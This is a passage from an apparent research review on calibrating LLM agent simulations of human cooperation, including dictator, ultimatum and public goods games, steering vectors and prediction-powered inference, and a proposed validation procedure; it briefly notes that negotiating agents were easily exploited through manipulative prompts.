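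Models' forecasting performance is also mixed outside survey experiments. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) studied experiments in everyday settings, and *The AI interviewer* reports an accuracy of about 78% over 276 of them. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on 40 published evaluations of real policies. The models were right 79.6% of the time, but they failed much more often when the result was counter-intuitive, and step-by-step reasoning helped less in those cases. Forecasts would be most valuable for policies with counter-intuitive results, since people can already predict the others with common sense.

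In all of these tests, each simulated person responds to a text or a situation and never to another person's choice, so a high score provides no evidence about feedback between agents.

### Forecasts scored against real events

Researchers seldom check agent societies against real events. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui et al., 2026) cites a review of 35 studies of such agents, 15 of which relied only on whether the behaviour seemed plausible. The paper's own project comes closest to a proper test, and includes 99 bills about AI, 38 of which passed. A method's score is the average of its accuracy on passed bills and its accuracy on failed bills, so guessing scores 50%.

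| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Checking only whether the bill is a US federal one | 86% |
| One model, text of the bill | 80% |
| One model, text and earlier events | 89% |
| Several agents combined | 96% |

The last score may look impressive partly because the models in that version were trained after 64% of the bills, so their training data may have included the results of many of the votes. A rule that uses no AI beat a model that was given the text of the bill.

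On a related task, predicting which groups a policy would benefit or harm, a single prompt that covered all 34 groups did better than separate agents for each group. Letting agents talk for 20 rounds brought no consistent improvement.

Le and colleagues also found that simulated cooperation depended on what the prompt suggested. In a simulation of the 2022 American controls on chip exports, none of 77 coalitions included both American and Chinese actors. When the instructions asked for a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 did. In another test, agents took a given action 6% of the time when nobody had proposed it, 36% after another agent made a full argument for it, and 40% when the prompt merely listed it as an option. A researcher who lists a joint treaty as an option may therefore create much of the support for it found in the simulation.

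No known forecast from an agent society has been scored against a real treaty, negotiation or market, although one may exist. Related projects have other aims. *TradeWar* (2026) simulates trade negotiations but describes its scope as non-predictive. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses material from a climate negotiation exercise to compare ways of solving negotiation games, not to forecast how talks will end. A convincing test would fix the prompts before real talks began, cover many negotiations and compare the forecasts with a simple baseline, such as how often similar talks succeed.

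### Students, states and companies

Most human benchmarks in this field come from students and online workers playing for small sums. States and companies may cooperate more because they employ lawyers and analysts, deal with the same partners for decades and can write penalties into their agreements. They also answer to voters or shareholders, which may make them less willing to make concessions. A treaty compliance rate of 37% would therefore be a poor guess for real governments, and simulated governments that comply 70% of the time could be closer to the real rate.

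This objection is right about the cooperation rate, but it doesn't validate the simulation. Without a human benchmark, nobody knows whether 70% is too high or too low, and the forecaster still needs some reason to believe it. Laboratory data are more useful for checking how agents respond to changes in incentives, since governments also face deadlines, risks and partners who cheat. If an agent ignores a change in risk in a game with three possible payments, calling it a finance ministry in the prompt gives no reason to expect better. An agent that responds as students do may still be wrong about states, because real institutions may respond to incentives differently. Failing this check is therefore a good reason to doubt a simulation of states, but passing it is only weak evidence that the simulation will work.

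The expert teams in Lamparth and colleagues' study and the student groups in Solopova and colleagues' are closer to real institutions, but neither had a real country at stake. Historical records of treaties and price wars do involve real stakes, but there are few comparable cases, and a model's training data may include their outcomes. Simulating the actual decision-makers doesn't yet solve the problem either. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a study which found that digital twins, models built to imitate particular people, don't yet replicate those people's views.

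### When AI agents act for the parties

For any of the five companies that lets an AI agent decide whether to comply, the forecast has to use the agents' compliance rate. Suppose two companies delegate to agents that comply 70% of the time, while managers at the other three comply 37% of the time. If all five choose independently, the chance of full compliance is 0.70² × 0.37³ = 2.5%, compared with 0.7% if managers decide at all five and 17% if agents do. The forecaster therefore has to know which companies will delegate, as well as how the agents behave.

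If real companies let the same model decide for them, the correlation between its copies also belongs in the simulation. When five companies decide independently, the chance that all of them comply with an agreement is 17%, and the chance that none do is 0.2%. If they all use the same model and its copies always decide alike, those chances rise to 70% and 30%.

The agents' current behaviour may not last once money depends on it. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites experiments in which people easily exploited models through persistence and manipulative prompts. Opponents who discover this weakness will push harder, and clients who lose money will rewrite the agents' instructions or negotiate for themselves. A forecast that assumes agents will remain as accommodating as they are today probably predicts too much agreement, even if it describes today's agents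 perfectly.

A company may also delegate only part of a deal to an agent. The agent might negotiate and sign a supply contract, while human managers decide months later whether to honour it. Tests of the agent can then help forecast whether the companies sign, but forecasting whether they honour the contract still requires evidence about people.

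## Calibrating how often simulated agents defect

If agents represent people and cooperate too much, the obvious remedy is to make them defect more often. Researchers have tried or proposed at least six ways to bring simulated behaviour closer to human behaviour. Several can come close to a human average, but keeping the match when the game changes is much harder. Calibration therefore means adjusting a simulation until it fits human data, then testing it on data not used in the adjustment.

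### Mixing types of agents

Researchers can give agents different preferences and adjust the proportion of each type until the simulated population behaves like people. Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, had GPT-3 play dictator games from a 2002 study by Charness and Rabin. In each game, the dictator chooses between two fixed divisions, such as 600 for themselves and 400 for the other player, or 300 and 700. Without further instructions, the most capable version of GPT-3 chose the division with the larger total. When Horton told it to care only about its own payoff, about the total or about equality, its choices changed accordingly. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, found that a simulated population needed 52% selfish agents, 32% efficiency-minded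 agents (who maximise the total) and 15% inequity-averse agents (who minimise the difference) to match people.

In their 2026 revision of the paper, Horton, Filippas and Manning fitted mixtures for four newer models. They first recorded how often each type of agent chose the left-hand division in six games. A mixture's prediction for a game is the average of the three types' rates, weighted by their shares. They then looked for the shares that minimise the sum of squared differences between these predictions and what people chose.

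| Model | Selfish | Efficiency-minded | Inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 52% | 32% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 37% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 51% | 49% | 0% |

The selfish share is nearly the same across models, but the other two shares vary. The shares reflect how each model acts out a label, so researchers have to refit them for every model and can't use them to estimate how many people are selfish. One of the six human targets looks wrong. The revision uses 68% as the proportion of people who chose an equal split in one game, but the 2023 version reports that 31% chose it and 68% chose the alternative. Correcting this could shift the fitted shares.

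The researchers tested the calibrated mixtures on two-stage games that they had not used in the fit. In these games, the first player either takes a fixed division or lets the second player choose between two others. The mean squared error was 0.182 for agents without characters and 0.094 for the mixtures, so the root mean squared error fell from about 43 percentage points to 31. This is a real improvement, but 31 points is almost as large as the gap between agents that cooperate 70% of the time and people who cooperate 37% of the time.

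The method is also of little help with repeated games. Agents that care only about their own payoff can supply the missing free riders, but these dictator games don't show how the other agents should react to them.

### Rewording the prompt and reading the answer

Cera Palatsi and colleagues focused on how they asked the question and read the answer, without assigning characters. Their human data come from Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues, who had more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona play one-shot games with random partners. Mutual cooperation always earned each player 10 points, and mutual defection 5. The payoff for cooperating alone (S) ranged from 0 to 10 and the payoff for defecting alone (T) from 5 to 15, which gives 11 × 11 = 121 games. Only some of these are prisoner's dilemmas, and in others a player earns more points by cooperating whatever the partner does.

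When asked for a one-letter answer, Llama 3.1 8B chose almost at random. Its choices started to resemble people's when it wrote a long answer first and a second model extracted the choice. They came closer when the prompt took Llama through the payoffs step by step, and closer still when the second model discarded answers with arithmetic errors or contradictions. Terms such as "opponent" and "cooperate" made the models rely on memorised game theory, and some models defected just to beat the other player, even where defecting hurt both. The researchers therefore used neutral words in the final prompt and explained that only a player's own points counted.

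| | Average cooperation | Typical error per game | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.0% | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2% | 18 points | 0.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.8% | 25 points | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.2% | 30 points | 0.70 |
| Nash equilibrium | 50.0% | 31 points | 0.78 |

The typical errors are the square roots of the mean squared differences that the paper reports. Game theory comes closest to the human rate of average cooperation, missing it by only two points, but it has the largest game-by-game error in the table. Llama has the smallest. Some of Llama's error is noise, because each game had only 20 simulated plays, which can put a cooperation rate off by about 11 points.

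The same procedure left Llama 8 points below people and Mistral 24 points above them, so it measures a model's behaviour more cleanly but doesn't make that behaviour match people's. Filtering out illogical answers may even make the agents less like people, since Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues could find no consistent strategy in 12% of their players.

The researchers also used Llama to predict cooperation in 320 new games, with S and T each ranging from 0 to 20. Llama generally cooperates when S is at least as large as T, while game theory divides the games differently. The researchers preregistered the design of a human experiment to show which prediction is better, but left it for others to run. Until someone runs it, the evidence for Llama's accuracy is its good fit to old data, and Llama was the best-fitting of three models.

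The festival data offer another way to build a population. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues sorted people into five types, four of which follow a simple rule. Optimists (20%) cooperate if T is below 10, pessimists (21%) if S is above 5, envious players (30%) if S is at least T, and trustful players (17%) always. The remaining 12% choose at random. If everyone followed these rules exactly, cooperation would vary widely:

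| Kind of game | Types that cooperate | Overall cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (T above 10, S below 5) | trustful | 23% |
| Stag hunt (T below 10, S below 5) | trustful, optimists | 43% |
| Snowdrift (T above 10, S above 5) | trustful, pessimists | 44% |
| Harmony (T below 10, S above 5), with S below T | trustful, optimists, pessimists | 64% |
| Harmony, with S at least T | all four | 94% |

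The totals assume that the random players cooperate half the time. A population of constant cooperators and constant defectors would cooperate at the same rate in all five rows. Types defined by rules are therefore a better starting point for forecasting the effects of changed incentives, though these rules cover only one-shot games.

### Telling agents what to value

Researchers who want tougher agents usually tell them to be tough. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) measured how much such instructions change behavior in 2,700 ultimatum games with six models. They told each proposer and responder to be greedy, fair or selfless. The two then had up to five rounds to agree on how to divide $10.

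Greedy proposers opened with a greedy strategy in 896 of 899 games, but they settled for only 60% to 64% of the money on average. The researchers expected greedy people to demand at least 70%. In October 2026, the researchers corrected part of their analysis, which had included combinations of belief and strategy that never occurred. The corrected results suggest that agents pick a strategy that fits their belief but carry it out too mildly.

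This is weaker evidence of excessive fairness than it seems. The researchers estimated the 70% figure from the literature rather than measuring it in people playing the same game. It also refers to opening demands, whereas the 60% to 64% is what proposers ended up with after any haggling. Still, their opening demands missed the norm by more than fair proposers' did.

In the ultimatum games that Oosterbeek and colleagues collected, human proposers offered 40.4% on average and so tried to keep about 60%. The "greedy" agents thus ended up close to the average human proposer. A researcher could use greedy agents to represent typical people, but would then have no label for people who really are greedy.

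Yadav, Lan and colleagues suspect that post-training tempers the agents' greed, but they did not test base models, which would have been a natural check. Making agents reason about each other's beliefs and intentions seemed to bring their behaviour closer to the norms, but most of that effect disappeared when the researchers accounted for similarities between simulations. A stated selfish goal had similarly uneven effects in the collective-risk games, so researchers need to test how such a label changes behaviour.

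### Learning from individual people

Simulated agents can be based on records of real people instead of invented characters. Anthis and colleagues describe a project by Park and colleagues (2024), who interviewed 1,052 Americans for one to two hours each and put the transcripts in the agents' prompts. The agents predicted people's survey answers 85% as well as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did. This result provides no evidence about whether the agents would react to other players as those people would.

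Fine-tuning trains the model itself on human choices. Binz and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 70B on data from 160 psychology experiments to make Centaur, which predicted people's behaviour better than existing cognitive models. According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) trained a model on past social-science experiments, which brought its answers 36% closer to the human distributions than its base version's. The model also beat GPT-4o by 15%. Neither result shows how a society of such agents would behave over many rounds, where small errors can accumulate.

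All of these methods risk fitting the data too closely. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) gives the example of a $20 dictator game. Telling an agent to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 might reproduce the human offers perfectly, but the agent couldn't follow that instruction if the stake were $5. Holding back half the $20 offers as test data wouldn't reveal the problem, because the instruction would fit that half too. The instruction "You are self-interested but fair" might fit the $20 offers equally well and still work at $5.

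Manning and Horton therefore allow only instructions based on a theory of why people choose as they do. They fit these instructions to one game and test them on another. They started with the money-request game, which rewards players for asking for exactly one point less than their opponent. Their agents reasoned different numbers of steps ahead, in proportions fitted to fewer than 200 human choices. In four new games, these agents predicted people's choices with 53% to 73% less error than GPT-4o without special instructions. Agents based on historical figures or Myers-Briggs personality types sometimes matched people in one version of the game but failed to match them in others.

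In the largest test, Manning and Horton drew 1,500 games at random from a set of 883,320, some cooperative and some zero-sum, and had 4,500 people play one each. On average, their agents gave the choices people made 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o did, and 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium did. Because the sample was random, this result applies to all 883,320 games, with a known margin of error. It doesn't extend to other situations, such as keeping a treaty for ten years, which is very different from making a first move in a money game.

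Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a problem closer to repeated cooperation in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*. They used a language model to score participants in earlier experiments from 0 to 10 on features such as how sharply they cut their contributions after others behaved badly. A second model then played the games with these profiles in its prompt. The researchers kept a feature only if it made the model's behavior match people's more closely in every comparison, and they tested the selected profiles on new participants playing under new rules.

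In the table, an uninformed guess scores 0, and a second sample of people, compared with the first, would score 100.

| | No profile | Best general-purpose persona | One selected feature | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods games | −1.0 | 18.6 | 65.5 | 62.5 |
| Three-player bargaining | 40.5 | 50.8 | 77.5 | 53.1 |
| Money-request games | 12.2 | 37.1 | 73.5 | 70.8 |

The general-purpose personas were descriptions based on demographics and surveys. In public goods games, the most useful single feature was a person's tendency to withdraw after others free-ride, the reaction that lowers human contributions over time. But accurate information about how readily someone made promises or rewarded others increased the simulation's error, possibly because the model exaggerated how much these traits affect contributions.

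These are among the best results for any method of calibration, but they have three limits that matter for forecasts:

- Profiles don't transfer reliably. Those from money-request games scored −68.0 in public goods games, far worse than no profile at all.
- A good overall score can hide a wrong response. In the money-request games, the profiles improved the distribution of requests across many payoff rules, but agents without profiles better matched people's choices under each particular rule.
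- The most useful features changed when the researchers switched models.

Researchers can also use a calibrated society to predict the effect of a rule that nobody has tried. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) first checked their agents against a public goods experiment, then added a discussion before each round, which raised cooperation further. Zelmer's meta-analysis also found that people contribute more when they can talk. This makes the prediction plausible, but most people would have guessed it, so it is a weak test of the method.

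### Steering a model's internal activations

As a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can change these directly instead of changing the prompt. For cooperation, they could record the activations while the model reads selfish decisions and generous ones, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is a steering vector, *v*. Adding it while the model plays changes an activation *h* to

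h + αv,

where α sets the strength. A researcher could raise α until agents cooperated 37% of the time, or give each agent a different α to create variety.

Anthis and colleagues consider steering promising, but the successes they cite concern political attitudes and linguistic culture, not cooperation. They also cite studies that found limited benefits, harmful side effects and poor performance on unfamiliar inputs. A vector meant to make an agent selfish might also make it worse at arithmetic or more hostile, and the average cooperation rate wouldn't distinguish these effects from selfishness. Testing whether the steered agent still returns to cooperating when that serves its interests would be a better check. Steering also requires access to a model's internals, which rules out most leading closed models.

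### Correcting the results instead of the agents

A researcher can also leave the agents as they are and correct their results with a small human sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) developed a well-known method for this, called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, it works like this:

corrected estimate = average simulated choice + average difference between human and simulated choices in the human sample.

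Suppose 10,000 simulated choices average 70% cooperation. A researcher then has 200 people play the same game, and they cooperate 37% of the time, while simulated versions of those 200 people cooperate 70% of the time. Subtracting this 33-point gap from the original average gives a corrected estimate of 70 − 33 = 37%.

That is simply the rate among the 200 people, so the simulation has contributed nothing. It helps only if the simulated choices also predict which people cooperate, or in which situations. With a very large simulation and the most efficient version of the method, *n* people provide as much information as

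n / (1 − ρ²)

people would without a simulation, where ρ is the correlation between human and simulated choices. If ρ is 0.5, the 200 people are worth 267. If it is 0.1, they are worth 202, and recruiting two more people would have been easier.

Manning and Horton point out that the statistical guarantee requires human data that the model has never seen, which nobody can ensure with existing data. Fresh data solve this problem, but the correction still applies only to the population and game that the sample came from. In the simulated AI race, for example, Gemini 3 Flash chose unsafe development 36 percentage points more often than people when the maximum risk was 10%. At 90% risk, the model chose it 54% of the time and people 56%, so subtracting 36 points would change a nearly exact forecast to 18%.

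A proposal from May 2026 treats the gap between models and people as something to explain rather than adjust away. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* starts from two equations:

human choice = strategic baseline + δ

LLM choice = strategic baseline

The baseline is what game theory recommends, and δ is the deviation caused by people's limited ability to calculate. The paper argues that for well-known games, models retrieve the solution from their training text, so the limits that produce δ don't affect them. It concludes that researchers should identify the situations where δ is small and use language models only there. It predicts, for instance, that δ is larger when people face an identifiable opponent than when they see only group totals.

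The paper does not fit its proposed equations to data, and some of the evidence it cites contradicts the second one. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma the baseline is 0% cooperation, so the equation predicts that the model always defects, and people's δ is 37 points. But the paper cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in that game. GPT-3.5 would therefore need its own δ, larger than people's. The equations better describe a model like GPT-5 Nano, which almost always defected in Affonso's games, than the cooperative models that cause most of the concern.

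### How many defectors to add

Adding agents that always defect is perhaps the simplest adjustment, but it can go wrong. Suppose the original agents cooperate 70% of the time in a one-shot game and the human target is 37%. If a share *s* of all agents always defect, cooperation falls to 0.70 × (1 − *s*), so matching the target requires *s* to be about 47%.

Now suppose the game repeats and cooperation feeds on itself, so that each original agent cooperates with probability 0.14 + 0.8c, where *c* is the share of agents that cooperated in the last round. Left to themselves, these agents stay at 70%. With defectors among them, cooperation settles where

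c = (1 − s)(0.14 + 0.8c).

With s = 47%, that happens at only 13%. The defectors lower cooperation directly, and the others respond by cooperating less. To reach 37%, the researcher solves 0.37 = (1 − s) × 0.436, which gives s = 15%.

If the original agents start out as if everyone had been cooperating 70% of the time, the two populations develop like this:

| Constant defectors | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
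|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 37% | 23% | 17% | 14% | 13% |
| 15% | 60% | 52% | 48% | 42% | 38% |

A researcher who compares only the first round with the human rate would choose the first population, which is wrong from the second round on. The right share depends on how strongly agents react to one another. It would be 43% with the same starting point of 70% but the much weaker feedback of 0.16 estimated for the students in Aragón. The coin-flipping agents that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues added to their networks also change what the other agents do, so their number also needs to be checked against later rounds.

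Even 15% is only one of several ways to reach the target. The researcher could instead lower every agent's basic willingness to cooperate from 0.14 to 0.074, or weaken every agent's reaction to the others from 0.8 to 0.62. All three populations settle at 37%. Suppose a new policy then adds 0.05 to the basic willingness of every agent except the constant defectors:

| Adjustment | Before the policy | After the policy |
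|---|---|---|
| 15% constant defectors | 37% | 50% |
| Lower basic willingness | 37% | 62% |
| Weaker reaction to others | 37% | 50% |

The predicted effect of the policy is 13 or 25 points, depending on which adjustment the researcher uses. Choosing between them requires human data beyond the average. If some people never cooperate, whatever the others do, the first adjustment is the most realistic. If everyone sometimes cooperates, the researcher can choose between the other two by measuring how much people's cooperation changes after a good or bad round.

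### Memorised games

A model's training data may include descriptions of the experiment it is supposed to predict. If the model reproduces what people did in that experiment, the simulation will look more accurate than it would be in a new situation. If it reproduces the textbook solution instead, its agents may defect because the game resembles one in the training data rather than because of the incentives.

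Horton tested whether GPT-3 had memorized the results of Charness and Rabin's games by asking it what share of people had chosen the left-hand division in four of them. It answered 59%, 57%, 43% and 16%, while the correct figures were 31%, 78%, 100% and 52%. GPT-3 evidently couldn't recite the results, but a model that can't quote a number may still favor the choice that appears most often in its training data, and newer models memorize more of that data.

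Cera Palatsi and colleagues argue that memorization can't explain their results because their three models behaved so differently despite training on similar text. This is weak evidence, since one model may have memorized more than another. Their new games are a better safeguard against memorization. They also describe an experiment by Aher and colleagues (2023), who disguised Milgram's obedience study, in which people believed they were giving electric shocks, as a story about sleepiness and driving. An early GPT model obeyed 75% of the time, compared with 65% of people in the original study. This similarity is more convincing than it would have been with the original story, because the model couldn't simply continue a familiar description.

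It also helps to use experiments that became public only after a model's training data ended, as Na and colleagues did for their main models. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* recommends searching public training datasets for a new game's payoffs and names before testing a model on it. This search can't cover the private data of closed models, so it works best when the game is also disguised.

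### A test procedure

Before anyone uses a calibrated simulation for a forecast, it should pass five tests:

1. **Held-out games.** Fit the agents to some games and test them on others that involve similar motives but have a different structure. Fix the prompts and the pass mark in advance. If 100 people cooperate 37% of the time, the margin of error is about 9 points, so agents anywhere between 28% and 46% would be consistent with the data. A larger human sample makes the test stricter. Use each held-out game only once, because if 20 useless prompts each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

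2. **Changed stakes.** Raise and lower the payoffs, the risk and the number of players, and announce the last round in some games but not in others. Then compare how much the agents' cooperation changes with how much people's does. Include the change that the forecast is about, or the closest version of it that people can play in a laboratory.

3. **Spread as well as average.** Count how many players never cooperate, how many always do and how many follow the others, and compare these shares with the human ones. Check individual reactions too. Two human samples will also differ from each other, and the size of that difference shows how close a match is realistic.

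4. **Disguised games.** Present the same payoffs in at least five ways, with new stories and neutral labels, and give people some of the same versions. If the agents' cooperation varies with the wording much more than people's does, the calibration has probably fitted the wording. Horton, Filippas and Manning recommend reporting results under many versions of a prompt and publishing the code, because a researcher can otherwise keep trying prompts and report only the one that worked.

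5. **A recheck after each model update.** Repeat all of the tests whenever the developer changes the model, including the ones that the old version passed easily. An open model that the researcher can store avoids unannounced changes. If a new version fails, refit the agents on the original games and test them on fresh ones, because the researcher has already seen the answers to the old test.
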